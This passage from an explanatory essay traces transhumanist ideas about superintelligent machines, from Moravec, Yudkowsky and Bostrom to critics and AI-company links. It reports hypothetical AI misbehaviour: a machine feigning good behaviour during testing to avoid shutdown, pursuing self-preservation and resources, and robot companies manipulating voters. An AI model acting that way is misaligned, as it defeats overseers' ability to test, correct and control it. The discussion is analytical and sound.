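Free choices can also put pressure on other people. If most applicants to a university came from selected embryos, parents who disliked the practice might feel they had to use it for their own child's sake. Bostrom and Ord suggest that public health care could offer enhancement at an affordable price, so that it isn't limited to the rich. Officials would then have to decide which traits count as improvements worth paying for, which would give the state back some of the influence that parental choice was supposed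 to remove.

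## Why did some transhumanists turn to superintelligent machines?

Some transhumanists who wanted superhuman minds concluded that machines would have them first, because machines are easier to redesign than people. They thought a superintelligent machine could be a successor that inherits the world from humanity, a benefactor that ends ageing and disease, or a danger that kills everyone. Most gave it more than one of these roles, and the two most influential, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, have each changed their emphasis since the 1990s.

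### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec presented machines as humanity's successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He called them children because they would inherit human culture, though not human genes. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could carry on that culture without humans. Moravec imagined a world in which machines had "usurped" the human race, but he denied that this would be oblivion.

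In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec explained why he preferred machines to enhanced people. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but those brains would still be made of protein, which breaks down outside a narrow temperature range, and of neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times per second. He therefore called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot".

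Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion computer instructions per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010. They reached it several years early, but nobody knew how to program them to think like people. Moravec had already thought that robots would need to learn to see, move and imagine the results of their actions, as well as have fast hardware, and that human-level reasoning would be ready for them by about 2030.

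Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed transferring human minds into machines. A robot surgeon would simulate the top layer of a patient's brain and give the patient a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If the patient noticed no difference, the surgeon would remove that layer and start on the next. The transferred mind could then run a thousand times faster and exchange memories with others.

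After exchanging enough memories, people would mostly remember other people's experiences. Moravec accepted that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. Someone who transferred their mind to avoid being replaced might end up as fragments scattered among other minds, which is not much better than being replaced by a successor.

The comparison with children also makes the prospect sound gentler than it is. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but they don't expect to be pushed aside. They also assume their children will have lives worth living, whereas if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy the culture they inherited.

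In *The Age of Robots*, a paper in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, Moravec (1994) gave machines all three roles. Robot companies would do all the productive work, and people would tax them to pay everyone a pension from birth. Voters would keep the companies safe by building laws into their software, and would design robots that enjoyed serving. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligence would have to give up their legal rights as a human and leave, because Moravec considered unlimited superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth".

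This plan has a weakness. The companies would compete for customers by studying human psychology, and in *The Age of Robots* Moravec expected them to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company that could manipulate its customers could also manipulate the voters whose laws were supposed to control it.

The hope of replacing biological children has not disappeared. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests who worked in AI that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He thought people could upload their minds instead. The story is second-hand and concerns one host, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

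### Yudkowsky and the Singularitarians

In his early work, Yudkowsky emphasised the good a superintelligent machine could do. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls borrowing a book by Vernor Vinge from a library and reading that history would reach a point beyond human understanding. His next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

Yudkowsky was 17 when he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), saying it offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He also argued in the essay that minds smarter than ours would be utterly incomprehensible. These positions fit together badly, because if we can't understand what such minds would do, we have little reason to expect them to help us.

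In 1999, people who shared his goal started a mailing list to pool their time, money and influence. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out what they had in common. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to make it happen. A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, rather than just wanting the benefits for themselves.

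He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that he was working to end death, old age, poverty, torture and child abuse permanently. He hoped people would then be free to grow in intelligence and strength of personality for ever.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons to hurry. First, somebody would eventually create either a superintelligence or a weapon capable of destroying humanity, probably using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He preferred the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience. Second, any delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. Third, he thought that attempts to suppress a technology would shift its development to terrorists and rogue states.

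He was even prepared to consider a superintelligence that exterminated humanity. He thought dying in order to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. This is the most extreme version of the idea of machines as our successors, and it assumes that whatever replaced us would be better.

On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky announced a plan in *SITE* (2000) to reach the singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He was about twenty at the time, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *What does it do to your daily life*.

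### Why the Singularity Institute turned to safety

The Institute's original purpose was to build a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky once thought this would be safe because he was sure that a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical". He reasoned that if there is a true answer to the question of how to behave, a sufficiently intelligent machine will find it. The builders would then only have to make the machine intelligent enough.

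But a machine could know the right answer and still not act on it, just as a torturer can understand pain without wanting to relieve it. It might learn everything about human values and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. If so, greater intelligence would make the machine more dangerous unless its builders had given it the right goals.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on "Friendly AI", meaning a machine designed to be benevolent and to stay that way as it improved itself. In a revision of the *Principles* that April, he wrote that the idea had made things "a bit more complicated". He still hoped for a paradise, but he no longer treated it as an automatic result of intelligence.

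The Institute later changed its stated aim as well. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it sought to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky also told readers to forget the word "Singularity", which had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations".

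He eventually reversed his practical advice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls for a global ban on advanced AI, including the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. In 2000 he had opposed such bans, arguing that they would leave the technology to outlaws. That objection still applies to his new proposal, which is why he wants all major governments to enforce it.

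Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genetically enhanced people might one day be clever enough to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky has therefore returned to the older transhumanist hope of improving people, at least as a first step.

### Bostrom's change of emphasis

Bostrom's 1998 forecast was mainly about when superhuman AI would arrive, but by 2002 he was listing a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. A sufficiently powerful one might turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories, destroying people and their cities because they were in the way, even if it felt no hatred towards them.

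Nick Bostrom thought superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but that people would probably build one sooner or later. He also thought a benevolent one could protect people from other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. In 2003 he therefore recommended developing superintelligence with great care, but as soon as possible.

His 2014 book gives a fuller argument for the danger, starting with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, just as a brilliant person can devote a lifetime to stamp collecting.

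Very different goals lead to similar plans. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains more resources. The same three things would help a machine prove a theorem. Bostrom gave the example of a machine that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

He added that a dangerous machine might behave well during testing. If it knew its makers would switch it off for misbehaving, it would have a reason to cooperate until they could no longer stop it. Good behaviour from a weak machine would then be poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

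Critics of this argument can accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but deny that engineers are likely to build one. Modern AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing and from feedback on their answers, and nobody gives them one final goal to pursue above everything else. They may end up with many limited aims, as people do. But developers cannot yet read a system's aims directly, so they can't rule out that training has produced a dangerous aim.

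### Longer lives against the risk of extinction

Bostrom (2026) returns to the case for building superintelligence in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will. He rejects comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for no good reason.

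His simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

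The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Waiting reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate, which he sets at 1/40 (2.5%) a year, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year, and r measures how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19%. The table applies the formula to four rates of progress.

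| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or lower | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, safety research is slow, and the best option under the model is to launch a machine with an even chance of killing everyone. Another year of work would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population would die of other causes during that year.

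The model's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. He uses 2.5% because a constant rate at that level gives an average of 40 more years of life. Most deaths come late in life, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Over several decades the overestimate would shrink, because the people alive today would grow old.

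Other versions of the model change the waiting times. Caring less about the distant future favours a later launch if life afterwards is no better than life now. People who would refuse a coin flip between losing their remaining years and doubling them should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting decades, since most people would still live long enough to benefit.

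Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work into secret military projects. He does not recommend a particular policy.

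In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count people who do not exist yet. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, but extinction would also prevent every future generation from being born. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the world's present population. On that view, a delay of many decades could easily be worthwhile. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

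Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. In *optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper is best read as answering the narrower question of what selfish people alive today should want.

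Even for them, the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people, including many who would refuse.

### Doubts about a sudden singularity

The Extropian leader Max More doubted that a singularity would arrive all at once and expected surges of rapid progress instead. In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, he argued that superintelligent machines would still have to deal with companies, governments and ordinary people, all of which change slowly.

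A superintelligence might get around some of these obstacles by using robots or starting its own companies, but both would also take time. More's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower changes in the physical world. It is weaker for work done entirely on computers, and it does not show that a gradual transition would be safe.

In a 2008 online debate, the economist Robin Hanson, who also belonged to the Extropian movement, disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small improvements that spread between firms. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could suddenly produce a far better mind, much as a modest change in brains had separated humans from other apes.

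The AI industry has so far developed more as Hanson described. In 2026 several companies had systems of similar ability, and none stayed far ahead for long. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about machines that can improve themselves with little human help, so it has not yet been fully tested.

### Links to AI companies

These debates helped shape the companies now trying to build AGI. Shane Legg, who helped devise the Legg-Hutter score, won a $10,000 prize from a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and with Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division.

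That summer Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference the Institute organised in San Francisco. They hoped to meet Peter Thiel, a technology investor who helped fund it. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that they met him at a party at his house, where Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy, caught his attention by talking about chess. Hassabis waited until a later meeting to ask for money. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

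Bostrom's book appeared the same year. Elon Musk recommended it, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in 2015, a few months before he and Musk helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop both companies' main work.

Anthropic has similar connections. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donated to Yudkowsky's institute before he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised Bostrom's paper on timing in his newsletter and wrote that Bostrom had introduced many people to superintelligence and AI risk (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

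Some people who feared superintelligence helped to pay for its development. Many of them believed that somebody would build it anyway, and that it would be safer if careful people built it first. But every new company with this plan gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

The links show that transhumanists supplied some of the money and much of the early enthusiasm for AGI research, but not that the research would have failed without transhumanists. Modern AI depends on neural networks, which researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had developed for decades independently of transhumanism. Commercial success in recognising images and translating languages would probably have attracted investors anyway.

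### Comparisons with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared hopes for AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He noted that both groups of writers feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and believe that people will enter it in new and better bodies. In Moravec's version, machines provide the new world and people gain their new bodies through uploading.

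Moravec sometimes made the comparison with religion easy. *The Age of Robots* ends by reserving an earthly garden for "the meek" and banishing those who want to eat from the tree of knowledge. Yudkowsky named one of his principles "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer opens by citing Yudkowsky's beliefs and another scientist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous.

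Yudkowsky had anticipated the charge. The *Principles* define the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event that people would have to bring about with technology. He asked Singularitarians to keep any religious motives out of the engineering. Max More also rejected religious authority, and his Extropian principles call for reason and open debate.

The resemblance may also arise simply because people have always wanted to escape death and suffering, and religious leaders and technologists both promise ways to do so. A preacher and a doctor may both offer to cure the sick, but the preacher's promise has no bearing on whether the doctor's treatment works. Likewise, researchers have to study ageing and machines to find out whether a machine could end ageing.

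If someone expects superintelligence within 20 years because they are afraid of dying, their confidence is little evidence about the date. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of this bias in 95 forecasts of human-level AI. They found no clear tendency for forecasters to choose dates within their own lifetimes, though over a third predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing. Sotala had worked with the Singularity Institute, so he was not a neutral outsider, but the result suggests that fear of death is not the main problem with these forecasts.

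The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a related criticism in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He distinguished between judging an argument from the inside, by its premises, and from the outside, by the people who hold it. He suggested that most of us would avoid a group that wore strange robes and lived in a remote compound, even if we couldn't refute its beliefs. Belief in superintelligence struck him as a religion in which programmers build their own god, and which appeals to people who think they are too rational for religion.

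Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, so it is sensible to judge from the outside which ones deserve attention. But this is a rough guide, and better evidence should override it. The people who worry about superintelligence now include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI and who do not belong to any transhumanist group. Their agreement doesn't prove that the worry is justified, but it makes the comparison with a cult much less useful.

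Cegłowski also made arguments about the idea itself, separate from any question of religion. One was that great intelligence may bring less power than its admirers expect. Even Einstein, he joked, would struggle to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. That is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence can do anything, though people do get cats into carriers, usually by planning ahead, which is itself a use of intelligence.

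### The TESCREAL criticism

The 2024 paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres called transhumanism a later form of eugenics also makes a broader historical argument. They grouped seven movements under the name TESCREAL, an acronym made from the following:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here a movement for better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing
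- effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good
- longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority

They argued that these movements share members, funding and a vision of a technological utopia. In their view, that vision explains why companies are racing to build AGI, and it distracts from the harm existing AI systems do to people.

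The careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that the shared history is real, but a single label can hide important disagreements. In 2023, James Hughes, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh complained that earlier uses of the term ignored left-wing transhumanists and resembled a conspiracy theory. Yudkowsky wants to ban the technology that others given the same label are building. Many of the people who work on AGI may also do so for the salary or the scientific challenge.

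The history matters for some claims about AGI but not others. If a company says that AGI will benefit everyone, we can reasonably ask where its idea of a benefit came from and who had no say in it. An executive who regards posthuman life as the highest good might accept risks that most people would reject. But we can't learn from the history whether AGI is possible or would be dangerous.

Gebru and Torres's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything. Engineers usually test a product against a description of what it should do, such as the loads a bridge will carry or the languages a translation program covers. A machine meant to do everything has no such description. Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build systems for specific tasks.

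A defender of AGI could reply that people are general too, and we still test surgeons and pilots for particular jobs. Regulators could likewise approve a general machine one use at a time. That would work best if the machine did only the approved jobs. Unlike a human pilot, who cannot become a virologist overnight, a general machine approved to fly might already have a virologist's skills, and its examiners might not have thought to test for them.
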